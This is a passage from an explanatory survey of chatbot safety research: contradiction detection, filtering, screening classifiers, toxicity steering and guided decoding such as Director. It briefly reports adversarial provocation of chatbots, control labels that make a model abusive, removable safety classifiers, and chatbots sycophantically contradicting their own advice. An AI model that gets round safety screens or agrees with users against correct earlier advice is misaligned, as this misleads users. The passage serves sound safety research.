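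Their dataset, DECODE, contains contradictions that people wrote on purpose. Workers received part of a conversation from one of the four sets that BlenderBot was fine-tuned on, and added one or two messages so that the last one contradicted something its speaker had said earlier. They also marked the earlier messages involved. Nie and colleagues matched the resulting 17,713 contradicting conversations with as many ordinary ones. Three other people checked part of the collection, and only the 4,121 contradictions on which all three agreed went into the development and test sets. All three agreed on about 65% of what they checked, so even deliberate contradictions are often debatable.

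A second test set contains 764 conversations between people and a range of chatbots. The people were sometimes told to goad the chatbot into contradicting itself. Half of the conversations end with the chatbot contradicting itself.

Nie and colleagues then trained detectors, starting from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. One version reads the whole conversation as a single text. The other compares the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and takes the highest probability of contradiction.

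| Detector | Trained on | Accuracy, human conversations | Accuracy, chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | DECODE | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Message by message | DECODE | 93.2% | 84.7% |
| Message by message | Dialogue NLI | 76.5% | 75.3% |

The whole-conversation detector loses its apparent advantage when tested on chatbots' messages. To explain the drop, Nie and colleagues deleted the contradicted messages from test conversations, so that no contradiction remained. The whole-conversation detector then gave the right answer only 34.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the other detector. It had largely learned to recognize the wording of deliberate contradictions, much as the classifier that saw half of each Dialogue NLI pair had learned to guess the label.

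The 764 conversations contain 381 contradictions among 8,933 messages. The better detector caught 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions. It is more useful for ranking chatbots than for finding individual contradictions. Its average score for each chatbot had a correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found.

Finally, they used the detector to re-rank candidate replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. They tried beam search, which keeps the ten most probable replies as it builds them, and top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the 40 most probable. The table gives the share of replies that contradict the conversation, first according to the detector and then according to people.

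| Decoding | Detector, before | Detector, after | People, before | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 22.7% | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% | 1.1% | 31.8% | 25.6% |

The rates are high partly because BlenderBot had already contradicted itself in half of the contexts. Re-ranking helps less with beam search because its ten candidates are often rewordings of one another, so a contradiction in one appears in most. With top-k sampling, the detector flags only 1.1% of the re-ranked replies, while people still find contradictions in a quarter of them. Nie and colleagues expected the 1.1% to be too low, since the same detector chose the replies and graded them.

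This gap is also the best reason to doubt that the perplexities in the unlikelihood experiment predict how a model behaves in conversation, because the researchers again measured success on the kind of labelled pairs they had trained on. The experiment does show that a model can learn from negative examples that are wrong because of their context, which He and Glass's list of insults could not represent. In 2020 it was still unknown how much less such a model would contradict itself. According to *MoCoRP* (2025), a later persona-based chatbot called BoB became more consistent through unlikelihood training on inference data from outside dialogue.

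### How researchers measure self-contradiction now

Researchers still build datasets of contradictions. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) lists several, including the Chinese dataset CDConv, which distinguishes contradictions within a sentence, contradictions with the conversation history, and confusion over which speaker is which. But many researchers now prompt a large language model to detect contradictions instead of training a detector.

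Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define one such measure, line-to-line consistency, for a conversation in which the model gives replies r₁ to r_T:

C = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

The sum runs over every reply after the first, and i runs over all the replies before it. J is 1 if the judge finds two replies consistent and 0 if not, so a reply fails if it conflicts with any earlier one. This measure uses DECODE's message-by-message design, with a general-purpose judge instead of the trained classifier. A separate measure, prompt-to-line consistency, compares each reply with the description of the character the model is playing.

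In casual conversation, the judge's line-to-line verdicts agreed with human ones 94% of the time. Three small open models scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on line-to-line consistency in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. Meta's Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.99 on this measure but 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency, so it rarely contradicted its own replies but often departed from its character. When it played a patient in therapy, its line-to-line score was only 0.68.

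Abdulhai and colleagues also trained this model with the judge's prompt-to-line verdicts as a reward, and its score in casual conversation rose by 58.5%. This training uses replies the model itself writes, which avoids the main weakness of the 2019 experiment. But the same judge supplied the reward and measured the gain, as DECODE's detector had done in re-ranking. Human ratings also showed a gain, but they covered only ten conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that the reward may also penalize a speaker who has good reason to change their mind.

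Some tests now check whether a model contradicts itself by agreeing with the user. In one example from Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues' *MultiChallenge* (2025), a model tells a user to connect an e-reader to Wi-Fi and then register it. The user later says that the e-reader is connected and that they only need to choose a book. Most of the models tested agreed, contradicting the earlier instruction to register the device. On 50 conversations of this type, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45%, the highest of six leading models of 2024, and GPT-4o scored 14%. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only conversations that at least three of the six models had failed. Much stronger models have appeared since.

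The judges also had trouble with these conversations. A language model that read the whole conversation agreed with human raters on only 31% of verdicts, not much better than if it had passed every reply. Agreement rose to 94% when people wrote, for each conversation, a yes-or-no question that the judge could answer from the final reply alone. Such questions make the measurement reliable, but someone has to work out beforehand what the contradiction would be, which nobody can do for a free conversation.

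*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the judges themselves. The researchers generate pairs of conversations about a reference document and plant a flaw in a single turn of one of them. For self-contradiction, a later turn quietly changes a qualifier in an earlier, correct claim. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. Among 21 judges, the weaker ones tended to name the same type of flaw every time. Rewriting the instructions for one mid-ranked judge did not bring it up to the level of the best.

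## Filtering, rewriting and screening compared, from 2020

Simpler alternatives to negative training include deleting offensive conversations before training, rewriting them, or leaving the model unchanged and checking its replies before users see them. Xu and colleagues compared these methods in 2020 on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and on 400-million-parameter models. They did not test the unlikelihood loss, although three of them, Margaret Li, Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston, had applied it to dialogue the year before. A later pretraining experiment did compare that loss with filtering. The 2020 results provide a baseline for judging negatively trained chatbots of that time.

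### What happens to one training example

In one example, somebody writes, "I hate everyone. Acceptable?", and gets the answer, "I accept that I hate you too." Ordinary likelihood training on this exchange would make a model more likely to give that answer.

Filtering runs a safety classifier on each context and reply in the pretraining data and deletes the pair if the classifier flags either. This kept 70% of the Reddit data. Another version deletes all of a person's posts if the classifier flags more than 12% of them, which kept only 30% of the data.

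Baked-in safety keeps the context and replaces the reply with a non-sequitur. The new target is "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", followed by one of 1,087 safe topics, in this case Party City, a chain of party shops. Training then uses the ordinary loss, and the finished chatbot runs without a classifier.

To see how replacement differs from deletion, suppose that after "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" the model gives "I" a probability of 0.3 as the first token and "Hey" 0.01. A likelihood step on the replaced example pushes the score of "Hey" up by 0.99 and that of "I" down by 0.3. If the developer deletes the example instead, the model gets no step for this context, and its reply depends on what it has learned from similar ones. Baked-in safety therefore lowers the probability of the bad reply without a special penalty and, unlike the unlikelihood loss, also determines which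 reply replaces it. However, the model learns only one way to handle a hostile remark. It also learns to change the subject after some harmless remarks, because the classifier flags exchanges even when only the reply was offensive.

With control tokens, the developer leaves the exchange unchanged and adds a label to the context, which here would mark the reply as unsafe. After training, the developer attaches the "safe" label to every conversation. Xu and colleagues also tried style labels, such as "calm" and "hostile".

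Word blocking and screening happen after training. Word blocking stops the decoder from producing listed offensive words. Screening uses a two-stage model, which runs a safety classifier on the user's message and on the chatbot's intended reply, and sends a non-sequitur if the classifier flags either one. The conversation then continues as normal, with the non-sequitur included.

### Replies to ordinary Reddit threads

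Xu and colleagues tested filtering only on the 400-million-parameter models, because each version needed its own pretraining. The table gives the classifier rate on Reddit contexts and the generation F1 on ConvAI2, before and after fine-tuning on BlenderBot's four sets of paid conversations.

| Pretraining data | Flagged, before | Flagged, after | F1, before | F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.9% | not tested | 0.153 | not tested |
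| Unsafe authors removed | 11.1% | 6.4% | 0.157 | 0.184 |
| Unsafe exchanges removed | 5.8% | 6.8% | 0.154 | 0.185 |
| Baked-in safety | 0.05% | 13.2% | 0.072 | 0.187 |
| Baked-in safety, with many non-sequiturs in fine-tuning too | – | 0.2% | – | 0.186 |

Before fine-tuning, removing unsafe exchanges works much better than removing unsafe authors and discards less than half as much data. Xu and colleagues conclude that a lot of the offence on Reddit comes from people who are usually civil. Neither method harmed perplexity on ConvAI2, which went from 17.3 to 17.2 with both.

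After fine-tuning, the two kinds of filtering perform about equally well. It is hard to say how much either still contributes, because there is no fine-tuned model with unfiltered pretraining for comparison. Fine-tuning cut the larger BlenderBot's rate from 19.3% to 10.0% without any filtering. If it had the same effect on the unfiltered small model, that model's rate would be about 8%, and filtering would have lowered it by only another point or two. This estimate is shaky because the effect of fine-tuning clearly varies between models.

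After pretraining, the baked-in model gave non-sequiturs so often that its F1 fell by half. Fine-tuning on polite conversation then restored its F1 but removed nearly all of its safety, even though nothing in the fine-tuning data encouraged offence. The model kept a low rate of offensive replies only when the fine-tuning data also contained many non-sequiturs.

For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues mostly skipped the compute-heavy pretraining and added the non-sequiturs when fine-tuning BlenderBot. They could then use a weight to adjust how often training drew a rewritten example. The last column below divides the flagged share by the share of replies other than non-sequiturs. This gives an upper limit on how often the classifier flagged replies the model wrote itself.

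| Weight on rewritten examples | Non-sequiturs, Reddit contexts | All replies flagged | Other replies flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot) | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 12.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Xu and colleagues chose the last version for their further tests and report that baked-in safety cuts the classifier rate from 10.0% to 0.9%. Most of this cut comes from changing the subject. A chatbot that changed the subject at random in 66.1% of cases, and otherwise behaved like BlenderBot, would already be down to 3.4%. The rest of the improvement may come from the model picking the right moments to change the subject, or from its other replies becoming milder.

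The model's 66.1% non-sequitur rate on Reddit contexts is also more than twice the share of Reddit exchanges that the classifier had flagged in the training data (about 30%). On ConvAI2 contexts, the same model used a non-sequitur only 0.2% of the time. One possible explanation is that the model learned to change the subject whenever a conversation looked like Reddit. The four sets of paid conversations contain little to flag, so the rewritten examples probably came mostly from Reddit, and this shortcut would have reduced the model's loss. A model with baked-in safety from the start of pretraining showed the same pattern more strongly, with non-sequiturs for 97.2% of Reddit contexts and 0.4% of ConvAI2 contexts.

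Word blocking did little to lower the share of replies the classifier flagged, which fell from 10.0% to 9.1% or 7.9% depending on the list, even though the listed words disappeared completely. Word lists are weak because they miss most of what the classifier flags. The classifier flagged 21.4% of DialoGPT's replies to Reddit contexts, but only 0.1% of those replies contained a listed word.

Control tokens worked well on small models that had only been pretrained. The classifier flagged 16.1% of replies without a label, 6.1% with "safe" and 3.8% with "calm". On the full BlenderBot, fine-tuning with the safety label reduced the rate only from 10.0% to 8.0%. Publishing such a model also gives users a way to make it abusive, because the labels work even more strongly in the other direction. "Hostile" raised the small model's rate to 81.4% and "cruel" raised it to 85.9%.

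### Replies to provocation

The 180 provocative conversations behind the OK rate come from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a dataset that Xu and colleagues collected with paid workers. The conference version of the comparison, Xu, Ju and colleagues' *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), included a second human test with 180 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, written by people who had not been trying to trick a chatbot.

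The table shows the share of replies judged safe in each test and how often judges preferred conversations with the model to those with BlenderBot. The standard classifier was trained on existing collections of offensive messages. The self-labelled classifier was also trained on conversations labelled by an earlier classifier. Only the BAD classifier was trained on provocative conversations with chatbots.

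| Model | OK rate (provocative) | Safe, Wikipedia comments | Preferred to BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 55.0% | 67.8% | – |
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 68.3% | 24% |
| Baked-in safety from the start of pretraining | 68.3% | 100% | 45% |
| Baked-in safety in fine-tuning, standard classifier | 75.6% | 99.4% | 46% |
| Baked-in safety in fine-tuning, self-labelled classifier | 78.3% | 100% | 49% |
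| Two-stage, self-labelled classifier | 83.9% | 97.8% | 51% |
| Two-stage, standard classifier | 87.2% | 98.3% | 45% |
| Two-stage, BAD classifier | 94.4% | 97.8% | 47% |

With so few conversations the OK rates are imprecise. For an OK rate q measured on n conversations, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 √(q(1 − q)/n)

The 95% margin of error is 3.4 points either way for the model with 94.4% safe replies (170 out of 180). It is about 5 points for the other two-stage models, 6 for the fine-tuned baked-in models and 7 for BlenderBot. The BAD classifier's lead over the standard one is therefore probably real. The difference between 75.6% and 78.3% is only five replies and could easily be due to chance.

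Xu and colleagues never used the BAD classifier to rewrite training data, so comparing the best baked-in model (78.3%) with the best two-stage model (94.4%) is unfair to baked-in safety. With the standard classifier in both roles, screening leads by 87.2% to 75.6%, more than sampling error would explain. With the self-labelled classifier, it leads by 83.9% to 78.3%, which might be chance. Screening also removes more of the worst replies. The judges thought most people would find 12.2% of BlenderBot's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% or 9.4% for the fine-tuned baked-in models, 3.3% with the standard classifier as a screen, and 0.6%, a single reply, with the BAD classifier as a screen.

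Baked-in safety comes out slightly ahead on Wikipedia comments because they resemble the standard classifier's training data, which included a collection of such comments. The classifier reliably detects open abuse, so the rewritten examples taught the chatbot to change the subject after such abuse. Baked-in safety falls well behind under provocation because the BAD workers used other methods. Their later instructions advised them to ask open questions about sensitive topics and to avoid obvious profanity, which produced more unsafe replies from the chatbots.

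A baked-in model inherits the classifier's blind spots, which already limit the two-stage model to 87.2%. It also imitates the classifier imperfectly, which may account for the further drop to 75.6%. Screening has the added advantage that the classifier can read the finished reply, while a baked-in model has to choose the non-sequitur at the first token, before there is any reply to judge. If the user's message is harmless in itself, the model would have to anticipate that its own answer will be offensive.

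The model with safety baked in from the start of pretraining scored low, which fits the idea that it learned a shortcut. It changed the subject almost every time in Reddit threads, but the provocative conversations look more like ConvAI2, with talk of pets and hobbies between the offensive remarks.

The 94.4% is probably optimistic. The BAD classifier was trained on other conversations from the same collection, and none of the 180 test conversations came from attempts to provoke the model that uses it. They came in equal parts from six other versions of BlenderBot, including the standard two-stage model and the fine-tuned baked-in ones. Workers became more successful at provoking a chatbot as a conversation went on, apparently by discovering that chatbot's weaknesses, and a fixed set of conversations gives them no chance to do that.

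When workers attacked each model live during the collection of BAD, 29.4% of BlenderBot's messages were unsafe, compared with 19.3% and 24.2% for the fine-tuned baked-in models and 9.9% and 10.9% for the two-stage models with the same classifiers. Xu and colleagues warn against treating these figures as an evaluation, since the workers' skill changed during the collection. Still, the models rank in much the same order. There is no such figure for the BAD classifier.

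The replies that the BAD classifier failed to flag can sound ordinary. When asked whether it would kill another person if no one could see, the chatbot said that this was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could do it.

This test almost entirely leaves out filtering. No human judge saw replies by the filtered 400-million-parameter models, either to provocative conversations or to the Wikipedia comments. The nearest substitute is DialoGPT, whose developers had removed offensive sections of Reddit from its data, and its OK rate of 52.8% is no better than BlenderBot's. But it is a poor substitute, because it has 345 million parameters and removing whole sections of Reddit is a much cruder filter than removing individual exchanges, as its classifier rate of 21.4% suggests. (It did reach 61.7% when it had to write longer replies.) Xu and colleagues reasonably expected filtered models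 to do badly under provocation, because a model trained without abusive text may simply copy the abuse it receives, but their experiments don't test this.

Control tokens failed to improve replies when tested. A small model had an OK rate of 60.0% with the "calm" label and 62.2% without a label. The "hostile" label lowered the rate to 21.1%.

### Engagingness and the stock reply

None of the baked-in or two-stage models in the table differed significantly from BlenderBot in engagingness. But the choice of stock reply mattered. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a baked-in model to say that it was sorry and not sure what to say, judges preferred BlenderBot by 60% to 40%. A stock reply that changes the topic at least gives the user something to answer.

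These scores come from friendly conversations, in which the stock replies hardly ever appeared. The two-stage model with the BAD classifier used a non-sequitur in 0.3% of its replies, and the standard baked-in model used none. The test therefore shows that the safety methods leave small talk intact, but not how people react when the chatbot keeps changing the subject. BlenderBot had called taking people's things in the park a lot of fun, and with the BAD classifier it offers to talk about Cheetos instead. That is safer, but the chatbot could well also change the subject when a user quotes an insult to complain about it.

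Xu and colleagues also tried a classifier that flags politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual topics. Combined with the BAD classifier, it gave the highest OK rate, 96.6%, but that was only four more OK replies than with the BAD classifier alone. With the topic classifier alone, the chatbot changed the subject in 8.0% of replies in friendly conversation, and judges preferred BlenderBot by 63% to 37%. With the standard classifier added, the chatbot changed the subject just as often but tied with BlenderBot. Xu and colleagues could not explain this result, and it suggests that differences of several points in engagingness don't mean much.

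### Should safety be part of the model?

Xu and colleagues recommend the two-stage model with the BAD classifier, but they would prefer not to need a separate screen. The screen makes an open model harder to share and takes extra memory and computation, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. They add that a chatbot should eventually understand when what it is saying is unsafe.

The extra memory a safety classifier needs is a fairly weak argument against using one. Xu and colleagues trained safety classifiers in two sizes. The larger has 622 million parameters according to the 2020 paper and 311 million according to the 2021 version, so it would add roughly a quarter or an eighth to the size of a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. The smaller is less than half that size and detected unsafe messages almost as well on most of their test sets.

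The argument that a safety classifier can be removed is stronger, but only for models that people can download, because a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers controls the classifier. Safety trained into the model can also be lost. In the 400-million-parameter experiment, a round of fine-tuning on harmless conversation raised the share of replies that a classifier flagged as unsafe from 0.05% to 13.2%. Removing trained-in safety takes more effort than deleting a classifier, but someone could do it by accident.

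A separate screen is also easier to improve. Replacing the standard classifier with the BAD one raised the OK rate by seven points without changing BlenderBot itself. A baked-in model benefits from a better classifier only after retraining on newly rewritten data. A developer could use both methods, but Xu and colleagues did not report testing the combination.

### Filtering since 2020

Other researchers were testing the same methods on general language models, which continue a text instead of holding a conversation. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had models continue each one 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a widely used automatic toxicity classifier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used the same test on models with 1.4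 billion parameters. They pretrained these models on C4, a large collection of web text, filtered at three levels of strictness.

The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. This is a much harsher measure than the share of toxic replies.

| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-2, word blocking | 81% | 43% |
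| GPT-2, control token | 84% | 44% |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| C4 model, unfiltered | 87% | 44% |
| C4 model, 85% of data kept | 63% | 28% |
| C4 model, 57% of data kept | 56% | 20% |
| C4 model, 22% of data kept | 41% | 17% |
| C4 model, unfiltered, with screening | 31% | 5% |
| C4 model, 22% of data kept, with screening | 8% | 1% |

Word blocking and control tokens are as disappointing here as they were for BlenderBot. Stricter filtering helps more, but even the model trained on the most strictly filtered data produces toxic text after 41% of hostile openings. Screening the output of a model trained on unfiltered data works better than discarding 78% of the data. Screening generates up to four continuations and returns the first that a separate classifier finds harmless, or the least harmful one if none passes. Filtering and screening also work well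 together, so it is unfortunate that the BlenderBot comparison doesn't include a two-stage model trained on filtered data.

Human raters confirmed that the methods of Welbl and colleagues reduce toxicity. But the raters disagreed with the automatic classifier more often when a model had been strongly detoxified, and much of what the classifier still flagged did not seem toxic to them. The last few points of improvement in the classifier's score may therefore mean little.

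Developers use the same classifiers to choose what to delete, and the classifiers make systematic errors, such as giving higher toxicity scores to texts that merely mention gay people or are written in African American English. Filtering this way leaves less text by and about these groups in the training data, and Welbl and colleagues found that a model trained on the filtered data is worse at predicting such text, even when the text is friendly. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several detoxification methods and found that all of them also raised perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, though by less than on toxic tweets. Welbl and colleagues consider its results consistent with their own finding that detoxification can increase social bias.

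Filtering can also make models worse at identifying toxicity, which matters particularly for chatbots. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), models pretrained on filtered versions of C4 and the Pile, another large text collection, produced less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. This supports the worry that a chatbot trained on filtered data won't recognize abuse.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and argue that developers should keep some toxic text on purpose. Their reasoning starts from the way networks store concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept i with a direction vᵢ of length 1, they define entanglement as

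Eᵢ = maxⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where j runs over all the other concepts. A value of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to every other one, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. If toxicity is entangled with something harmless, then pushing the model away from toxicity damages the harmless concept too. In a toy network with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the pattern became more common in the training data.

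They then pretrained models of one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous and notoriously abusive forum, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They tried three ways to reduce toxicity afterwards. Steering trains a linear classifier on each of the model's attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens), picks the 30 heads that best distinguish toxic text, and shifts their activations in the non-toxic direction while the model writes. The other two were supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

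The table shows average toxicity on the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings, on a scale from 0 to 100. The perplexities are for ordinary web text, calculated from the losses that Kenneth Li and colleagues report.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Perplexity, C4 only | Perplexity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
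| Medium steering | 20.4 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 |

Without further treatment, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4, as expected, but after every treatment it is less toxic. The benefit from steering is smaller than it looks, because steering also does more damage to the 4chan model. Medium steering of that model and strong steering of the C4 model give nearly the same toxicity at nearly the same perplexity. On a second test, with statements about minorities, the 4chan model is much less toxic at those settings (8.2 against 19.8), but the linear classifiers were trained on text from the same dataset. The DPO result is more convincing because toxicity is less than half as high and perplexity hardly changes.

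Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. With more 4chan data, the steered models became more toxic again. Kenneth Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both the 4chan model and the C4 model. With strong steering, it succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model, a difference that could be due to chance.

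They describe this as a definitive answer to whether to filter. That is too strong a claim for results from small models, a single source of toxic text and an automatic judge. The C4 model is also an odd stand-in for one trained on carefully filtered data, because Welbl and colleagues could still remove a good deal from C4. But the result undermines the assumption that cleaner pretraining data always makes a safer chatbot. It applies to developers who carry out the later treatment themselves. Without that treatment, the 4chan model has a toxicity score of 46.1 instead of 31.2.

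## Director and classifier-guided decoding, from 2022

A two-stage model checks a reply after the chatbot has finished it, and re-ranking helps only if one of the finished candidates is acceptable. Guided decoding uses a classifier while the chatbot is generating tokens, making an insult improbable before any of it is written. Early versions were slow or weak. Director, an architecture from 2022, made guided decoding take little computation by building the classifier into the language model.

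### Bayes' rule for the next token

Let x be the conversation so far, y₁ to yₜ the beginning of the reply, and a the event that the finished reply is safe. Bayes' rule gives

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · p(a | x, y₁, …, yₜ)

where ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their sum. The first factor is the chatbot's ordinary probability for the token. The second is the probability that the reply will turn out safe if it continues with that token. If both were exact, this would produce the same mix of replies as letting the chatbot write freely and throwing away every unsafe reply.

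The second factor is hard to obtain. A classifier for unfinished replies has to predict what comes next, since "You are" can lead to a compliment or an insult. An ordinary classifier would also need a lot of computation, because it would have to process the reply once for every token that might follow, and vocabularies often contain more than 20,000 tokens.

### PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and PACER

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the model's internal activations instead of scoring the candidates. Its method, PPLM, attaches a tiny classifier to the activations of an already trained language model, here the 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. For each new token, PPLM calculates how to change the stored activations for the earlier text to improve the classifier's score, and shifts them slightly in that direction. It repeats this 3 to 10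 times, then picks the token. Unchecked, these shifts soon produce nonsense that the classifier scores well, so PPLM also penalises departures from the original model's probabilities and mixes the old and new probabilities.

PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% on adversarial triggers, which are strings of text that an optimiser has chosen to provoke racist output. Among three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third. In a separate test on positive and negative sentiment, the shifts lowered human ratings of fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Generating several texts and keeping the best-scoring one raised the rating to 3.29.

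PPLM is also slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed it on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 at 3.1 seconds per token, about 50 times the 0.060 seconds the model takes unguided. Their own method, GeDi, took 0.095 seconds.

GeDi gets its speed from a second, smaller language model trained with two control tokens, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text. This model processes the text once under each label, and each pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a first token has a probability of 0.08 under the toxic label and 0.02 under the non-toxic label. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the text is non-toxic at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. The same calculation works for every other candidate, so GeDi needs two passes instead of one for each of 20,000 candidates.

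Comparing labels also reduces a side effect of control tokens, which is that the output resembles the training data. Krause and colleagues trained a small model on film reviews and had it continue the openings of book chapters in a positive tone. Judges mistook 61% of the results for film reviews. When the same model only guided GPT-2, the figure was 2%, because words typical of all film reviews are about equally probable under both labels, so their probabilities cancel out in the comparison.

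When people rated 100 samples per model for toxicity on a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3, GeDi lowered the average rating from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on its training, without reducing linguistic quality. The improvement is small in absolute terms because most of the unguided text was already harmless. Krause and colleagues also concede that language models used as classifiers are generally less accurate than models trained to classify, and they added a classification loss to partly compensate.

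*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains such a classifier by cutting each labelled text off after every token and giving each piece the label of the whole text. The classifier learns to predict the finished text's label from an unfinished piece. The decoder multiplies the classifier's output by the language model's probability, as in the formula above, but only for the 200 most probable tokens. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours. Judges found 74% of FUDGE's texts on the chosen topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's.

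Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topics and the formality of translations, so their results don't measure how well it prevents toxic text. They point out that FUDGE can't guarantee the desired property, because the classifier is approximate and the decoder considers only part of the vocabulary. Strictly, the formula also requires a classifier that predicts how the model being decoded would finish the text. Yang and Klein came close to that for poetry and topics by training on 10 million samples from GPT-2. A classifier trained on human writing instead predicts how people would finish the text, which may differ from how a chatbot would.

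FUDGE is slow when the classifier is a large transformer. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) therefore designed PACER, in *Am I Me or You?*, to score only the ten most likely tokens, and only at some positions, before re-ranking the finished replies. They built it for BlenderBot in a fantasy role-playing game, where the chatbot sometimes confused its own character with its partner's. For example, when it was playing a guest at a farm and a thief greeted it, it said that it was a thief and had come to steal. The table shows how often their classifier judged replies on a validation set to be in character.

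| Method | In character | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No re-ranking | 88.4% | 1× |
| Re-ranking finished replies only | 93.0% | 1.1× |
| PACER at 5% of positions | 93.3% | 1.2× |
| PACER at 33% of positions | 94.6% | 3.8× |
| PACER at every position | 96.3% | 11.5× |

The low-compute setting hardly improves on plain re-ranking, and the setting that clearly does takes more than eleven times as long as ordinary decoding. Shuster and colleagues also warn that these scores are biased, because the classifier that produced them also chose the replies. When people talked to the chatbots, PACER cut the share of replies with a mistaken identity from 6.5% to 4.3%, but the share with no fault also fell slightly, from 76.0% to 73.9%.

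Two of Shuster and colleagues' failed attempts matter for Director. In one, they applied the unlikelihood loss to tokens that revealed the wrong character, but people found at least as many mistakes as before. Shuster and colleagues suspect that too many other tokens lead to the same mistake and go unpenalised. In the other, they added classification layers to the chatbot itself. These layers could pick the speaker out of 427 characters 87% of the time, yet the chatbot's replies did not improve, and in the human test mistaken identity rose from 7.4% to 10.0%. So even if a network contains the information needed to recognise a bad reply, something has to apply that information when the network chooses a token.

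### How Director works

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) does this with a generator-classifier, a single network that both predicts the next token and scores every candidate for it. The work comes from Facebook's laboratory, by then called Meta AI, and two of its authors had worked on PACER.

At each position, a shared transformer turns the conversation and the reply so far into a vector h, which has 1,024 numbers in the chatbot experiments. Two output layers, or heads, then use the same vector. For a token v,

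P_LM(v) = exp(w_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(w_u · h)

P_class(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c_v · h))

where w_v and c_v are vectors that the model learns for that token. The language-model head is the usual softmax, whose probabilities add up to 1 across the vocabulary. The classifier head has a separate sigmoid output for each token, so all of its outputs can be near 1 if every continuation is harmless, or near 0 if none is.

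This design is fast because one matrix multiplication gives P_class for the whole vocabulary. That takes as little compute as the ordinary output layer, and the transformer has to run anyway. The drawback is that the candidate token enters the calculation only through c_v, in a single product with h, whereas FUDGE's classifier can process the token together with everything before it.

The training loss is

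L = L_LM + γ′ L_class

where L_LM is the likelihood loss on ordinary text and γ′ is a weight. For each token yₜ of a labelled reply, L_class is −log P_class(yₜ) if the reply is acceptable and −log(1 − P_class(yₜ)) if it is a negative example. In practice, training alternates between batches of ordinary text and batches of labelled text, and both kinds change the shared transformer.

The penalty for negative examples has the same form as the unlikelihood loss, but it acts on the classifier head. Unlike softmax outputs, the classifier's sigmoid outputs don't have to add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one bad token doesn't raise the others. The language-model and classifier heads are also separate, so a developer can decide after training how much weight to give each.

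Labels still cover whole replies, so every word of an insult counts as unsafe, including "I" and "are". This does less harm than one might expect. If a common word occurs equally often in safe and unsafe replies, the classifier's output for it settles near 0.5, and a factor that all the ordinary words share cancels out when the decoder rescales the probabilities.

The decoding rule is

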